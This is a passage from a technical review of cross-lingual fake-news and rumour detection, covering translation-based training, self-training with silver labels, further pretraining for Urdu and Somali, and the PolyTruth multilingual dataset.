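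DeepL had translated both the training pairs and the test pairs, which could favour translate-train because a detector trained on DeepL's Japanese may be better at handling DeepL's Japanese. Chang and colleagues therefore had professional translators produce a second version of 600 test pairs. On the professional version, translate-train's average lead, excluding English, was 3.4 points for mBERT and 2.8 for XLM-R, compared with 4.6 and 3.2 on DeepL's version of the same pairs. Most of the gain therefore seems real, though even the professional versions are translations from English.

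One of their examples shows why small errors may do little harm here. In the evidence, Roman Atwood is best known for his vlogs, and the claim is that he is a content creator. DeepL translated "vlogs" as "blogs" in both Japanese and Chinese. The sentence still supports the claim, but an error in a name or a date could have changed the verdict.

Translations can also make a detector's confidence more reliable. A well-calibrated detector is right about 90% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 90%, which helps fact-checkers decide which answers to review. Averaged over all six languages, the gap between mBERT's confidence and its accuracy was 9.1 points in zero-shot transfer and 5.0 with translate-train. Chang and colleagues reduced it further by training on each English pair x together with one of its translations x̃:

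penalty = L(x) + L(x̃) + λR

L is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. R grows when the detector gives different probabilities for the two versions, and λ sets its weight. With the best choice of R, the gap fell to 3.1 points, but average accuracy was 84.9%, lower than the 86.5% from simply mixing all the pairs.

XFEVER and the study by Chalehchaleh and colleagues reached opposite results. A plausible reason is that detectors in XFEVER compare claims with evidence, while those in the other study judge wording, but the two studies also used different data and languages. A direct test would translate one set of claims and compare how much accuracy a detector loses with and without the evidence.

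### When translation wins

The strongest results for translation come from languages that the encoder barely knows. Ebing and Glavaš (2023), in *To Translate or Not to Translate*, tested 40 languages with little text, using English training data and the large version of XLM-R. None of their three tasks involves deception:

- **Inference.** Does one sentence follow from another? The test covers ten indigenous languages of the Americas, none of which XLM-R saw in pretraining.
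- **Sentiment.** Is a text positive or negative? XLM-R had seen two of the ten Indonesian languages.
- **Names.** Which words name a person, place or organisation? XLM-R had seen three of the 20 African languages.

They translated with NLLB, a freely available model that covers 28 of the 40 languages. Besides the two standard methods, they tried round-trip translation, in which NLLB translates the English training texts into the target language and back. The detector trains on these texts as well as the originals, then classifies target-language texts translated into English. The aim is to expose the detector to NLLB's mistakes before it has to classify translated text.

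The table shows results for the 28 languages, as accuracy for inference and F1 for the other tasks. Translate-train here includes the English originals.

| Method | Inference | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.7 | 71.2 | 47.9 |
| Translate-train | 62.4 | 79.7 | 64.1 |
| Translate-test | 52.9 | 80.9 | 54.1 |
| Round trip | 63.1 | 81.6 | 53.6 |

Every translation method beat zero-shot transfer on every task. The gains for inference, up to 18 points, were much larger than those in XFEVER, whose languages were all in the encoders' pretraining text. Round-trip translation worked best for the two tasks that, like deception detection, label a whole text.

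Translate-test depends more on good translations than translate-train does. When Ebing and Glavaš replaced NLLB with Google Translate, the average for translate-test rose from 64.3 to 70.1 on the languages that both programs cover, while the average for translate-train hardly changed, from 72.0 to 71.8. In translate-train, the detector learns from many imperfect translations but classifies the original text, whereas in translate-test every translation mistake changes the text it has to classify.

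For the 12 languages that NLLB doesn't cover, Ebing and Glavaš substituted the most similar language it does cover. Translating the English training texts into covered languages raised the average from 54.1 to 60.5. With translate-test, NLLB translated each text as if it were in the similar language, and the average fell to 46.3, below zero-shot transfer.

Many of the test texts in this study are translations. Ebing and Glavaš warn that such texts are often easier to translate, so the methods may do less well on original writing. The sentiment results are also only a rough guide to deception. A translation that renders "terrible" correctly keeps most of the information needed to detect sentiment, but it may lose the hedging or sarcasm that deception detection relies on.

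The choice is less clear for a language that the encoder was pretrained on, such as Swahili or Hindi. Zero-shot transfer is the natural starting point, and translate-train adds little work because the team has to translate the labelled data only once. The team can then compare the two methods on a small set of labelled posts by people who write in that language. For a language that the encoder was not pretrained on, translate-train is the better starting point, even if the translation program can only translate into a related language.

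## Rumours in English and Chinese: training on the model's own labels

Translation is one way to get training texts in the target language. Another is self-training, in which the detector labels real posts in that language and then trains on its own labels. Researchers call these silver labels, as opposed to the gold labels that people assign. Tian, Zhang and Lau (2021), in *Rumour Detection via Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, used self-training to transfer rumour detectors between English and Chinese.

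They used two English datasets from Twitter and a Chinese one from Weibo, a similar platform.

| Dataset | Language | Rumours | Other posts | Average replies and quotes per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15/16 | English | 575 | 579 | 279 |
| PHEME | English | 1,123 | 1,123 | 26 |
| Weibo | Chinese | 2,313 | 2,351 | 247 |

The Weibo rumours are posts that the platform's operator had listed as misinformation. To match them, Tian and colleagues kept only the false rumours and the non-rumours from Twitter15/16. In PHEME, a rumour is a story that nobody had confirmed when it circulated, so some may have turned out to be true. About half of the posts in each dataset are rumours, so giving every post the same label would be about 50% accurate.

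The detector takes as input each post together with as many replies and quotes as fit into 384 tokens. Readers who doubt a rumour often say so in their replies, so the detector can use those doubts as well as the wording of the post.

### The loop

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Tian and colleagues continue the pretraining of mBERT or XLM-R on unlabelled posts in the target language. They use posts from the rumour dataset and an outside collection of 1.6 million English or 39,000 Chinese posts.
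2. They fine-tune the encoder on the source-language labels. The result is the first "teacher".
3. The teacher labels the target-language posts and gives each label a probability.
4. A filter discards every label with a probability below a threshold, which they set between 0.94 and 0.96.
5. They drop labels from the larger class until there are equal numbers of rumours and non-rumours.
6. A copy of the teacher, called the student, trains on the remaining silver labels. In one version, it also trains on the source-language gold labels.
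7. The student becomes the new teacher, and the procedure returns to step 3.

Tian and colleagues chose the threshold and the number of rounds based on results on development data. Accuracy rose quickly in the first few rounds and levelled off after four to seven. They don't say which language the development posts were in, so the test may not have been fully zero-shot.

In step 2, training leaves the vectors of the subword tokens unchanged. English and Chinese share few tokens, so fine-tuning on English would otherwise change the English vectors but not the Chinese ones. The layers above would then adapt to the new English vectors and become worse at processing Chinese.

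### Accuracy before and after

The table shows accuracy on the target language. The fourth column is for a student pretrained only on that language, with mBERT as its first teacher.

| Source → target | XLM-R, zero-shot | XLM-R, self-trained | Single-language BERT, self-trained | XLM-R, target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15/16 → Weibo | 64.7% | 81.2% | 81.3% | 94.8% |
| PHEME → Weibo | 68.1% | 77.4% | 79.0% | 94.8% |
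| Weibo → Twitter15/16 | 73.9% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Weibo → PHEME | 69.0% | 75.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

Self-training raised XLM-R's accuracy by 6 to 17 points, but left it 7 to 17 points behind XLM-R trained on target-language labels. On Weibo, zero-shot transfer from Twitter15/16 achieved about a third of the improvement that training on Chinese labels achieved over always giving the same answer. Self-training raised this share to about two thirds. When the version that also trains on source labels was given a fifth of the Chinese labels, its accuracy rose from 80.2% to 86.3%.

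Self-training made the detectors much worse in the source language. XLM-R scored 96.3% on Twitter15/16 after training on that dataset's English labels, but 57.6% after self-training on Weibo. Including the English labels in every round raised this to 96.2%. Across the four transfers, adding source labels changed XLM-R's target-language accuracy by between −1.7 and +2.5 points, so a team that needs one detector for both languages loses little accuracy in the target language by including them. With source labels included, XLM-R's F1 was between 74% and 83% for both classes in every target dataset, so self-training had not led it to predict the same class for everything.

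It is less clear which part of the loop produced the gain. The earlier method MultiFiT creates silver labels only once. When Tian and colleagues did this with an mBERT teacher and a single-language BERT student, the student was only 2 to 4 points more accurate than the teacher. The full loop added another 8 to 21 points. But it introduced repetition, the filter and the balancing all at once, and they report no test that separates the three.

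They did test two of the preparations, further pretraining and the fixed token vectors. These are mBERT's zero-shot scores, before any self-training:

| Preparation | Twitter15/16 → Weibo | PHEME → Weibo | Weibo → Twitter15/16 | Weibo → PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53.2% | 58.4% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Further pretraining | 56.6% | 61.8% | 50.9% | 61.6% |
| Fixed token vectors | 61.3% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
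| Both | 64.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 67.2% |

A common objection to self-training is that a poor first teacher model makes every later student model worse. Tian and colleagues reply that zero-shot detectors did reasonably well on this task. But without the two preparations, mBERT averaged 54%, which is close to guessing.

### How the loop can entrench errors

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 posts, half of which are rumours, and gets 700 right. It is confident about 400 posts and right about 360 of those, or 90%. Two quite different teachers fit this description:

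| | Unbiased teacher | Teacher biased towards "rumour" |
|---|---|---|
| Confident "rumour" labels | 200 (180 right) | 340 (300 right) |
| Confident "not a rumour" labels | 200 (180 right) | 60 (all right) |
| Right on the other 600 posts | 340 | 340 |
| Right overall | 700 | 700 |

A student trained on the unbiased teacher's labels can become more accurate than the teacher. The teacher may recognise some Chinese rumours by a clue it learned from English, such as replies that ask for a source. Those posts also contain Chinese slang, which the teacher could not have learned from English posts. A student that learns to associate the slang with rumours can then find rumours whose replies don't ask for a source. The 40 wrong labels do little harm if the mislabelled posts have nothing in common. If the student gets 80% of the other 600 posts right instead of 57%, and does no worse on the first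 400, overall accuracy rises to 84%.

With the biased teacher, 85% of the silver labels are "rumour". A student that used this label at the same rate would call 850 of 1,000 posts rumours when only 500 are. At least 350 of its answers would be wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed 65%, which is lower than the teacher's. The next round would start from this worse detector.

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes this problem, known as confirmation bias, in image classification. Training on wrong predictions makes a model more confident in those predictions and harder to correct. The bias can arise even with balanced data. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found that silver labels for images were heavily skewed towards some classes, although classes were of equal size in both the labelled and unlabelled sets.

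Balancing the biased teacher's silver labels, as in step 5, would leave 60 of each kind. The student would no longer learn that most posts are rumours, but it would have 120 labels instead of 400. About seven of the 60 "rumour" labels would still be wrong. If those seven posts were all official health warnings, and no warning was labelled "not a rumour", the student would learn that health warnings are rumours. Further rounds would probably reinforce the mistake.

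Restarting each student from the model trained on source-language labels might limit the damage. *Improving Cross-Lingual Reading Comprehension with Self-Training* (2021) does this in every round, so errors can pass to later rounds only through the silver labels. In Tian and colleagues' loop, errors can also pass through the parameters, because the student starts with the teacher's.

### When rumours are rarer in the target language

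Balancing suited Tian and colleagues' data because half of the posts were rumours. A team with no target-language labels usually doesn't know the true share of rumours, which may be much lower.

The unbiased teacher in the example is confidently right about 36% of the posts in each class and confidently wrong about 4%. If only 100 of the 1,000 posts are rumours, it confidently labels 36 of them "rumour", along with 36 of the 900 other posts. Half of its "rumour" labels are therefore wrong, although 90% of its confident labels are still right overall. For any share s of rumours, the proportion of "rumour" labels that are right is

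0.36s / (0.36s + 0.04(1 − s))

This is 90% when half of the posts are rumours and 50% when a tenth are. It falls to 16% when 2% are rumours, which is roughly the share of Bulgarian COVID-19 training tweets that appeared false. Balancing doesn't correct these errors, and it teaches the student to expect rumours in half of all posts.

A difference in class proportions between the source and target languages can make matters worse by biasing the first teacher. *Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier* (2022) tested a standard self-training method on images, using classes that were rare in the labelled data but common in the unlabelled data. The method assigned most images from the two rarest classes in the labelled data to the two most common. Transfer between Ozcelik and colleagues' English and Polish posts would carry a similar risk, because most of the English posts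 are false and most of the Polish posts are true.

Some methods choose silver labels separately for each class. *CReST* (2021), which classifies images, keeps more of the labels for rare classes. *Class-Adaptive Self-Training for Relation Extraction with Incompletely Annotated Training Data* (2023), which finds relationships between things named in a text, measures precision and recall for each class on labelled development data, then keeps more labels from classes with high precision and low recall. Without target-language labels, a team could measure precision and recall only in the source language, and the example above shows how far precision can fall when the class shares change.

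Haroon's check of counting a detector's answers also works on silver labels before they are balanced. If the share of "rumour" labels rises from round to round while the posts stay the same, self-training may be reinforcing a bias.

### Languages with little pretraining text

*Cross-lingual COVID-19 Fake News Detection* calls Chinese a low-resource language, but only labels for this task are scarce. mBERT and XLM-R were both pretrained on plenty of Chinese text, and there was enough to pretrain a Chinese BERT, which was the best student model for Weibo. Tian and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about languages that barely appear in an encoder's pretraining data.

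In such a language, the first teacher might do no better than guessing, and its silver labels would then contain almost no information about rumours. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a simple model of character sequences that had no pretraining. On 28 African-language tasks involving news topics and tweet sentiment, zero-shot transfer recovered little of the performance that target-language labels gave, except between languages that shared a script, vocabulary or class proportions. A multilingual encoder with a small amount of text in the target language should do better, but results on Chinese don't show how much better.

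The filter may also work less well. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in low-resource languages and in those that differ greatly from English. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) reports the same problem for models trained on English questions, with Bengali as an example. If a detector is overconfident, far more than 5% of the labels that pass a 0.95 threshold can be wrong.

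*Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer without Parallel Corpus* (2023) chooses the threshold by testing several values on labelled source-language data. This requires no target-language labels, but a threshold that works in English may be too low in Bengali. Ahuja and colleagues reduced the mismatch with temperature scaling, which divides the detector's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, this changes how many labels pass the threshold but not their order of confidence, so it cannot help if the most confident labels are wrong.

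### Later tests

No published study seems to have tested a loop like Tian and colleagues' on misinformation in a language with little pretraining text. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection with Pseudo-Label Fine-Tuning*, by Zia, Castro and colleagues, applies silver labels to languages with few labels for hate speech. Hate speech is often recognisable from its wording, so success there would not guarantee success with rumours.

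*Zero-Shot Rumor Detection with Propagation Structure via Prompt Learning* (Lin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) tested zero-shot transfer to Cantonese and Arabic posts about COVID-19. The paper discusses Tian and colleagues' loop but does not include it in the comparison. Its results still show how poor the loop's starting point could be. Ordinary fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 51.8% with English training posts and 48.1% with Chinese ones, while always answering "not a rumour" would have scored 58.7%. The English-trained detector had an F1 of 0.583 for rumours and 0.220 for other posts, although rumours were the smaller class. It evidently labelled too many posts as rumours, like the biased teacher in the example.

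The subject of the posts probably contributed as well as their language, since the training posts covered many subjects and the test posts only COVID-19. Even between English and Chinese, ordinary fine-tuning scored 60% to 62% on posts about the pandemic, slightly below the 63% for always answering "rumour". One of the two training sets was the Twitter15/16 data that Tian and colleagues had used. Lin and colleagues' method, which also learns from how replies spread, reached 64.0% on the Cantonese and Arabic posts with English training data and 67.2% with Chinese.

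The closest attempt in a smaller language concerns Estonian health news. In *CAPS*, Tetsmann, Kangur and colleagues (2026) started from labelled English datasets and produced 8,795 labelled Estonian articles by combining measures of similarity in meaning, some manual annotation, and a classifier whose confident predictions became labels. Because of the manual annotation, the study did not test self-training without target-language labels, but annotators could catch a biased classifier's mistakes before they became training data.

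## Urdu and Somali: further pretraining on unlabelled text

Before self-training, Tian and colleagues continued pretraining their encoders on unlabelled posts in the target language. Other teams use this step without self-training. It helped mBERT even with English and Chinese, and it might help more with a language that the encoder handles poorly.

### Why an encoder reads some languages poorly

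XLM-R's pretraining text contains 55.6 billion tokens of English, 730 million of Urdu and 62 million of Somali. Training oversampled languages with little text, so each Somali sentence was used over a hundred times as often as each English one. But repeating sentences doesn't add new words or subjects to the training text.

The tokenizer has the same problem. Its vocabulary comes from a similarly uneven mix of languages, so it splits more words into pieces in languages with little text. *Are Multilingual Models the Best Choice for Moderately Under-resourced Languages?* (2021), a study of Catalan, gives an example that mattered for news during the pandemic.

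| Tokenizer | How it splits "coronavirus" |
|---|---|
| Catalan model | coronavirus |
| XLM-R | corona + virus |
| mBERT | corona + vir + us |

The Catalan model keeps the word whole because much of its training text was recent. mBERT dates from 2018, before the pandemic, and splits the word into pieces. The pieces "vir" and "us" also occur in many unrelated words, so the model has to infer the meaning from the combination. Names of new politicians, parties and medicines cause the same difficulty.

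Researchers measure how much a tokenizer splits words by its "fertility", which *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) defines as the average number of subword tokens per word. A fertility of 1 means every word stays whole. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports an average fertility of 3.1 for mBERT and 2.6 for XLM-R on selected words in 42 languages. mBERT's figures ranged from 2.05 in English to 4.75 in Greek.

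Fertility is lower in ordinary text, which contains many short words. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) reports that XLM-R needs 1.51 tokens per word in Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India, while a tokenizer built for Sindhi needs 1.15. XLM-R accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so about 340 words of a long Sindhi article fit, compared with about 450 if it used the Sindhi tokenizer.

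Further pretraining doesn't change the tokenizer. mBERT would still split "coronavirus" into three pieces, but they would appear together often enough for it to learn what they mean in combination. It replaces characters missing from its vocabulary with an "unknown" token, so it can't learn anything from them. *Specializing Multilingual Language Models* (2021) addresses this by adding target-language tokens to the vocabulary before continuing the pretraining.

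### A million Urdu news articles

*Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026), which presents a corpus of three minority languages, calls further pretraining the most direct remedy for poor performance in languages with little text. It cites Ebrahimi and Kann, who raised XLM-R's F1 score for finding names by 6.29 points using only the New Testament.

For fake news, the main test is in Urdu, which has about 232 million speakers and which another team used as a source language for Bengali. Ali, Pfahringer and Smith (2025), in *Fake News Classification in Urdu*, trained their detectors in three stages:

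1. They continued the pretraining of XLM-R and mBERT on a corpus of 1,038,340 Urdu news articles, using 80% of it for training. They cut the text into chunks of 128 tokens and went through the data seven times.
2. They added new layers for classification and trained only these on labelled Urdu texts, for 20 passes.
3. They trained the encoder and the new layers together for another 20 passes, changing the parameters more slowly to preserve what the encoder already knew.

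The baselines were the original encoders, put through stages 2 and 3 only, and a linear support vector machine trained on weighted word counts. All the labels were in Urdu, so the experiment measures how much further pretraining improves a detector that already has target-language labels, not how well detection transfers from English.

The four labelled datasets differ in where their fake texts came from.

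| Dataset | Texts | Share fake | Source of the fake texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | 10,083 | 50% | Unreliable websites or crowdsourcing |
| UFN2023 | 4,097 | 60% | Unreliable websites or crowdsourcing |
| UFN2021 | 2,000 | 48% | English fake news, machine-translated with human supervision |
| UrduFake2021 | 1,300 | 42% | Journalists hired to write false versions of real articles |

The labels in UrduFake2021 come closest to intent labels, because the journalists knew that what they wrote was false. They also imitated the style of real news, which should make their articles harder to detect.

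The next table shows accuracy in per cent. "Extra" means that the encoder had gone through further pretraining.

| Dataset | Word counts | mBERT | mBERT, extra | XLM-R | XLM-R, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | 89 | 93 | 93 | 91 | 93 |
| UFN2023 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| UFN2021 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 89 | 91 |
| UrduFake2021 | 73 | 64 | 62 | 84 | 85 |

With further pretraining, XLM-R gained one or two points on all four datasets. Each test set holds a fifth of the texts, so one point on UrduFake2021 is about three articles. Only the gain on Ax-to-Grind, roughly 40 texts out of 2,000, is hard to explain by the choice of test texts. If further pretraining made no difference, gains on all four datasets would still occur about one time in 16. Further pretraining probably helps slightly, but repeated training runs would provide stronger evidence.

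Some of the benefit may come from overlap between the pretraining corpus and the test data. The million-article corpus came from Geo News, Dawn News and other regulated Pakistani outlets, and regulated outlets also supplied real articles for the labelled datasets. Ali and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates between the two. If the corpus included some of the real test articles, XLM-R might distinguish them from fake ones partly because it had already been trained on them, an advantage that would not extend to new articles.

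The choice of encoder mattered far more than further pretraining. On UrduFake2021, XLM-R was 20 points more accurate than mBERT before further pretraining. On UFN2021, counting words worked as well as the best encoder. Ali and colleagues suggest that, because the dataset is a translation, its real and fake articles differ enough in vocabulary to make this possible. Haroon found that real and fake texts in Ax-to-Grind differ in length, which is also an obvious clue, although Ali and colleagues describe all its texts as short headlines.

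### Why mBERT did not benefit

Further pretraining did teach mBERT to predict Urdu text. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(hidden token))

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Further pretraining lowered XLM-R's perplexity from 11.11 to 3.33 and mBERT's from 12.39 to 2.10. But mBERT's accuracy stayed the same on two datasets and fell by two points on the others.

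Ali and colleagues conclude that lower perplexity does not guarantee better classification. They attribute XLM-R's generally higher scores to its larger size, its greater exposure to Urdu and the way its developers varied the hidden tokens during pretraining. These advantages may also have helped XLM-R use the news articles, but the experiment doesn't test them separately.

Word splitting is another possible explanation. If mBERT splits an Urdu word into four pieces and training hides one, the other three often reveal it. mBERT could then lower its perplexity by learning how Urdu words are spelled rather than what they mean. Ali and colleagues sometimes hid whole words to discourage this, but with a probability of only 0.2. Hiding whole words every time would show whether spelling explains the result. The two encoders' perplexities also aren't directly comparable, because the encoders predict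 different pieces.

After further pretraining, mBERT's F1 on UrduFake2021 rose from 0.58 to 0.69, but its accuracy fell from 64% to 62%. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes both changes as declines. The F1 scores also seem to be for the real articles rather than the fake ones. Before further pretraining, mBERT had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.43, which would give the reported accuracy of 64% if they were calculated for the 150 real articles in the test set, but about 74% if they were calculated for the roughly 110 fake ones.

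On that reading, mBERT classified about 70 of the 260 test articles as real before further pretraining and about 170 afterwards, without becoming more accurate. Labelling every article real would have been right 58% of the time, so neither version had learned much. Ali and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small for mBERT. But a classifier using word counts reached 73% with the same amount of data, so different training settings might have helped too.

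### A model built for Somali

Somali has far less pretraining text than Urdu, so further pretraining could help it more. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) started from AfroXLMR, a version of XLM-R already further pretrained on African languages. They trained it on another 3.56 million unlabelled sentences from social media and news in 14 African languages, including 169,335 in Somali, after removing texts that resembled their labelled data.

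Further pretraining raised the mean F1 over five runs for recognising emotions in Somali posts from 48.8 to 54.9. It hardly changed the F1 for detecting hate speech in Somali (55.7 before and 55.6 after). The same unlabelled text helped with one task and not the other, so neither result is a good guide to how it would affect deception detection.

Mohamed, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did test on fake news in *Detection of Somali-written Fake News and Toxic Messages on the Social Media*, but they pretrained a new model from scratch instead of continuing with an existing one. Their model, SomBERTa, has a vocabulary of 70,000 Somali tokens. They gathered about 160 million tokens of Somali text, more than twice as much as XLM-R was trained on. Most of it came from two existing collections, CIRAL and the Somali part of XLM-R's corpus. They added the Somali text used to train AfriBERTa, a model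 for 11 African languages, along with BBC articles and 75 books.

For the labelled data, they collected 3,710 Facebook posts and had two annotators check each one against credible sources and a list of criteria. They kept 1,897 posts on which both agreed. Of these, 1,005 came from BBC News Somali and the news site Jowhar, and 892 came from five channels known for spreading false information. They also collected about 3,000 comments on three public controversies, such as changes to the constitution, and the annotators labelled each comment as toxic or not.

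They fine-tuned SomBERTa and seven other models on the Somali labels. The table shows the accuracy of six of the eight.

| Model | Somali in pretraining? | Fake news | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SomBERTa | Only Somali | 95.0% | 84.0% | 94.2% |
| AfriBERTa | Yes | 94.5% | 83.3% | 95.2% |
| AfroXLMR | Yes | 92.6% | 81.7% | 94.8% |
| mBERT | No | 91.8% | 79.5% | 93.0% |
| English RoBERTa | No | 92.1% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
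| English BERT | No | 90.5% | 79.0% | 92.6% |

The Somali model, SomBERTa, came first for fake news and toxic comments, but only by a very small margin. The fake-news scores are all consistent with a test set of 380 posts, which would mean SomBERTa got 361 right and AfriBERTa 359. SomBERTa came third on news topics, even though its pretraining text included articles from the same news dataset.

English BERT scored 90.5%, which suggests that the fake-news test requires little knowledge of Somali. The model was trained on about 1,500 labelled posts, too few to learn a language from. It may have learned to recognise the channels instead. If most real posts came from the two news outlets and most fake ones from the other five channels, a recurring phrase or punctuation habit could identify the source. Training on some channels and testing on others would show how much accuracy depends on recognising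 the channel.

A single-language model may not be the best choice for other languages with little text. In *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (2020), BERT models built separately for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba all did worse than mBERT. Even in Somali, AfriBERTa nearly matched SomBERTa with about a fifth as much Somali text, possibly because it had also learned from other African languages.

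### The argument from Luxembourgish

Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* that small languages need both transfer and work on the language itself. They use Luxembourgish as a favourable case for transfer. It has only about 400,000 speakers, but it is closely related to German, borrows heavily from French and has an unusually large online presence for its size. They reason that if transfer falls short even here, it will probably fall further short in most other languages with little text.

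Their evidence comes from several earlier studies, many of them their own:

- **Paired sentences.** In four public collections of English sentences with supposed Luxembourgish translations, the share of "Luxembourgish" sentences in some other language was 1%, 21%, 70% and 99%. The group obtained better pairs from a local news publisher by matching articles that appeared within three days of each other, which required knowing how the publisher's sites worked.
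- **Sorting texts by topic.** A common method trains a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then asks it whether a text fits each topic. This worked less well in Luxembourgish than training on synonyms and translations from a dictionary.
- **Prompting language models.** Examples with instructions in English, French or German and answers in Luxembourgish worked better than examples entirely in Luxembourgish.

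The first two findings show the value of language-specific work, and the third shows that such work can benefit from other languages. None of them involves deception, and Philippy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully validated their assumption that Luxembourgish is a best case. Their advice still applies to a team building a fake-news detector. They recommend checking how heavily the tokenizer splits words, and whether the model confuses the language with a related one, before relying on transfer.

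### Text, computing time and labels

Further pretraining needs clean text in the target language, and a large collection may contain less of it than its size suggests. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) examined a large collection of Somali web text that its publishers had already cleaned. Exact duplicates made up 17% of the documents, and 56% of those that remained after the first cleaning steps contained garbled characters. One widely used language-identification program recognised only 3 of 40 Somali test texts. Cleaning about 1.4 million documents took roughly an hour on a laptop, so the main difficulty is finding someone who knows the language well enough to check the result.

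Further pretraining takes more computing power than fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset. Belay and colleagues used three graphics processors. Ali and colleagues trained for seven passes, but the error on held-out text barely changed after the first, so a team with limited resources could probably stop much earlier.

The encoder may also forget other languages as it learns more about one. That matters little if the labels are in the target language, as in the Urdu and Somali studies, but a detector trained on English labels still needs the encoder to match English with the target language. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* describes adapters, small modules added to the encoder that have far fewer parameters to train than the whole encoder. If the original parameters stay fixed, removing the adapter restores the original encoder.

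Unlabelled news can teach an encoder how Urdu journalists write, but not which stories are false. Each Urdu detector still needed about 900 to 6,900 labelled training texts, and the Somali detectors needed about 1,500. A team without such labels has to take them from another language or create silver labels. The team also needs some target-language labels to check whether further pretraining helped, because judged by perplexity alone, mBERT would have seemed to gain more than XLM-R.

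## PolyTruth: one detector trained on more than 25 languages

The Urdu and Somali detectors each learned from labels in a single language. Pooled training uses labels from many languages to train one detector for all of them, so a language with few labels can benefit from the others. In *PolyTruth*, Gouliev, Wang and Waters pooled data from more than 25 languages and compared five pretrained models.

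### Debunked claims and generated corrections

The false statements are 30,243 claims that European fact-checking organisations debunked between 2009 and 2024. They come from MindBugs Discovery, a search tool that helps journalists find debunked claims, as its developers explain in NGI's *Interview with Ioana Cheres & Mihai Topor (MindBugs Discovery)*.

A detector also needs true statements to learn from, so for each false claim, Gouliev and colleagues used OpenAI's language models, through the company's API, to generate a true statement on the same subject. When they had no direct correction, they chose a true statement from a news article in the same language and on the same topic. They don't say how many statements came from each source, but they label all the true ones "synthetic" in their chart of the data. The full dataset has 60,486 statements, half of them true.

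Because the statements are paired, each subject appears about equally often among the true and false ones, so a detector can't succeed just by learning that claims about vaccines are usually false. Length is also a weak clue, since both kinds of statement mostly have 10 to 15 words.

Russian has the most false claims, 4,488, and Portuguese, German and Czech have more than 3,000 each. Polish, Arabic, Hungarian and Romanian have about 1,000 each, while Estonian, Latvian and Azerbaijani have fewer than 500 each. Gouliev and colleagues trained on 80% of the statements, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 10%, about 6,000 statements. They removed tags such as "(Hoax)" and kept all statements from one fact-check in the same set. However, fact-checkers in several countries often debunk the same rumour, so the Czech version of a rumour could be in the training set and the Slovak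 version in the test set.

### Five models

The comparison includes mBERT, the base version of XLM-R, and three other models. XLM is an older encoder that also learned from translated sentence pairs. RemBERT is an encoder with 580 million parameters, about twice as many as XLM-R. mT5 generates the word "true" or "false" instead of using a linear layer. The last two columns show the average F1 for false claims in two groups of languages.

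| Model | Accuracy, all languages | F1, high-resource group | F1, low-resource group |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 79.3% | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| XLM | 81.0% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| mT5 | 84.6% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| XLM-R | 85.4% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| RemBERT | 87.1% | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so all five models learned something that separates the two kinds of statement. RemBERT's lead over XLM-R is small but statistically significant. RemBERT took three hours to train on two graphics processors, whereas XLM-R took an hour and a half on one.

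The low-resource scores look worse next to a suitable baseline. Gouliev and colleagues compare F1 with the 0.50 expected from random guessing, but a program that called every statement false would score 0.67. In the low-resource group, XLM only equals this score and mBERT falls below it. mBERT may still do better than guessing, because a detector with the same F1 of 0.61 would be right 68% of the time if it found half of the false claims and wrongly flagged 14% of the true statements.

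### Which languages are low-resource?

A language is "low-resource" here if the dataset contains few claims in it. Greek, Bulgarian and Slovak qualify, although all three have plenty of text for pretraining. The scores therefore don't show how RemBERT would do in a language such as Somali, where pretraining text is also scarce.

The boundary between the groups also shifts. Gouliev and colleagues first define the high-resource group as the ten languages with at least 1,000 statements, from Russian down to Hungarian. When they calculate the averages, they list Spanish, English, French, Italian and Polish as high-resource, and Bulgarian, Greek, Hungarian and Slovak as low-resource. This moves Hungarian to the low-resource group and leaves out the four largest languages. Hungarian has about 1,000 false claims, so it probably raises the low-resource average.

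The training set is eight times the size of the test set, so a small language with 400 training statements has only about 50 for testing. With that few, a score near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, calculated the same way as for the Bulgarian tweets.

On Greek, RemBERT scored 0.78, XLM-R about 0.75 and mBERT around 0.60. Chance could easily explain the gap between RemBERT and XLM-R, but probably not mBERT's much lower score. Averaging over four languages reduces the margin of error to about five points, so mBERT's weakness in the low-resource group seems real, while the four-point gap between XLM-R and RemBERT remains uncertain. Gouliev and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces random variation from training but not the uncertainty due to the test set's size.

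### How pooled training differs from zero-shot transfer

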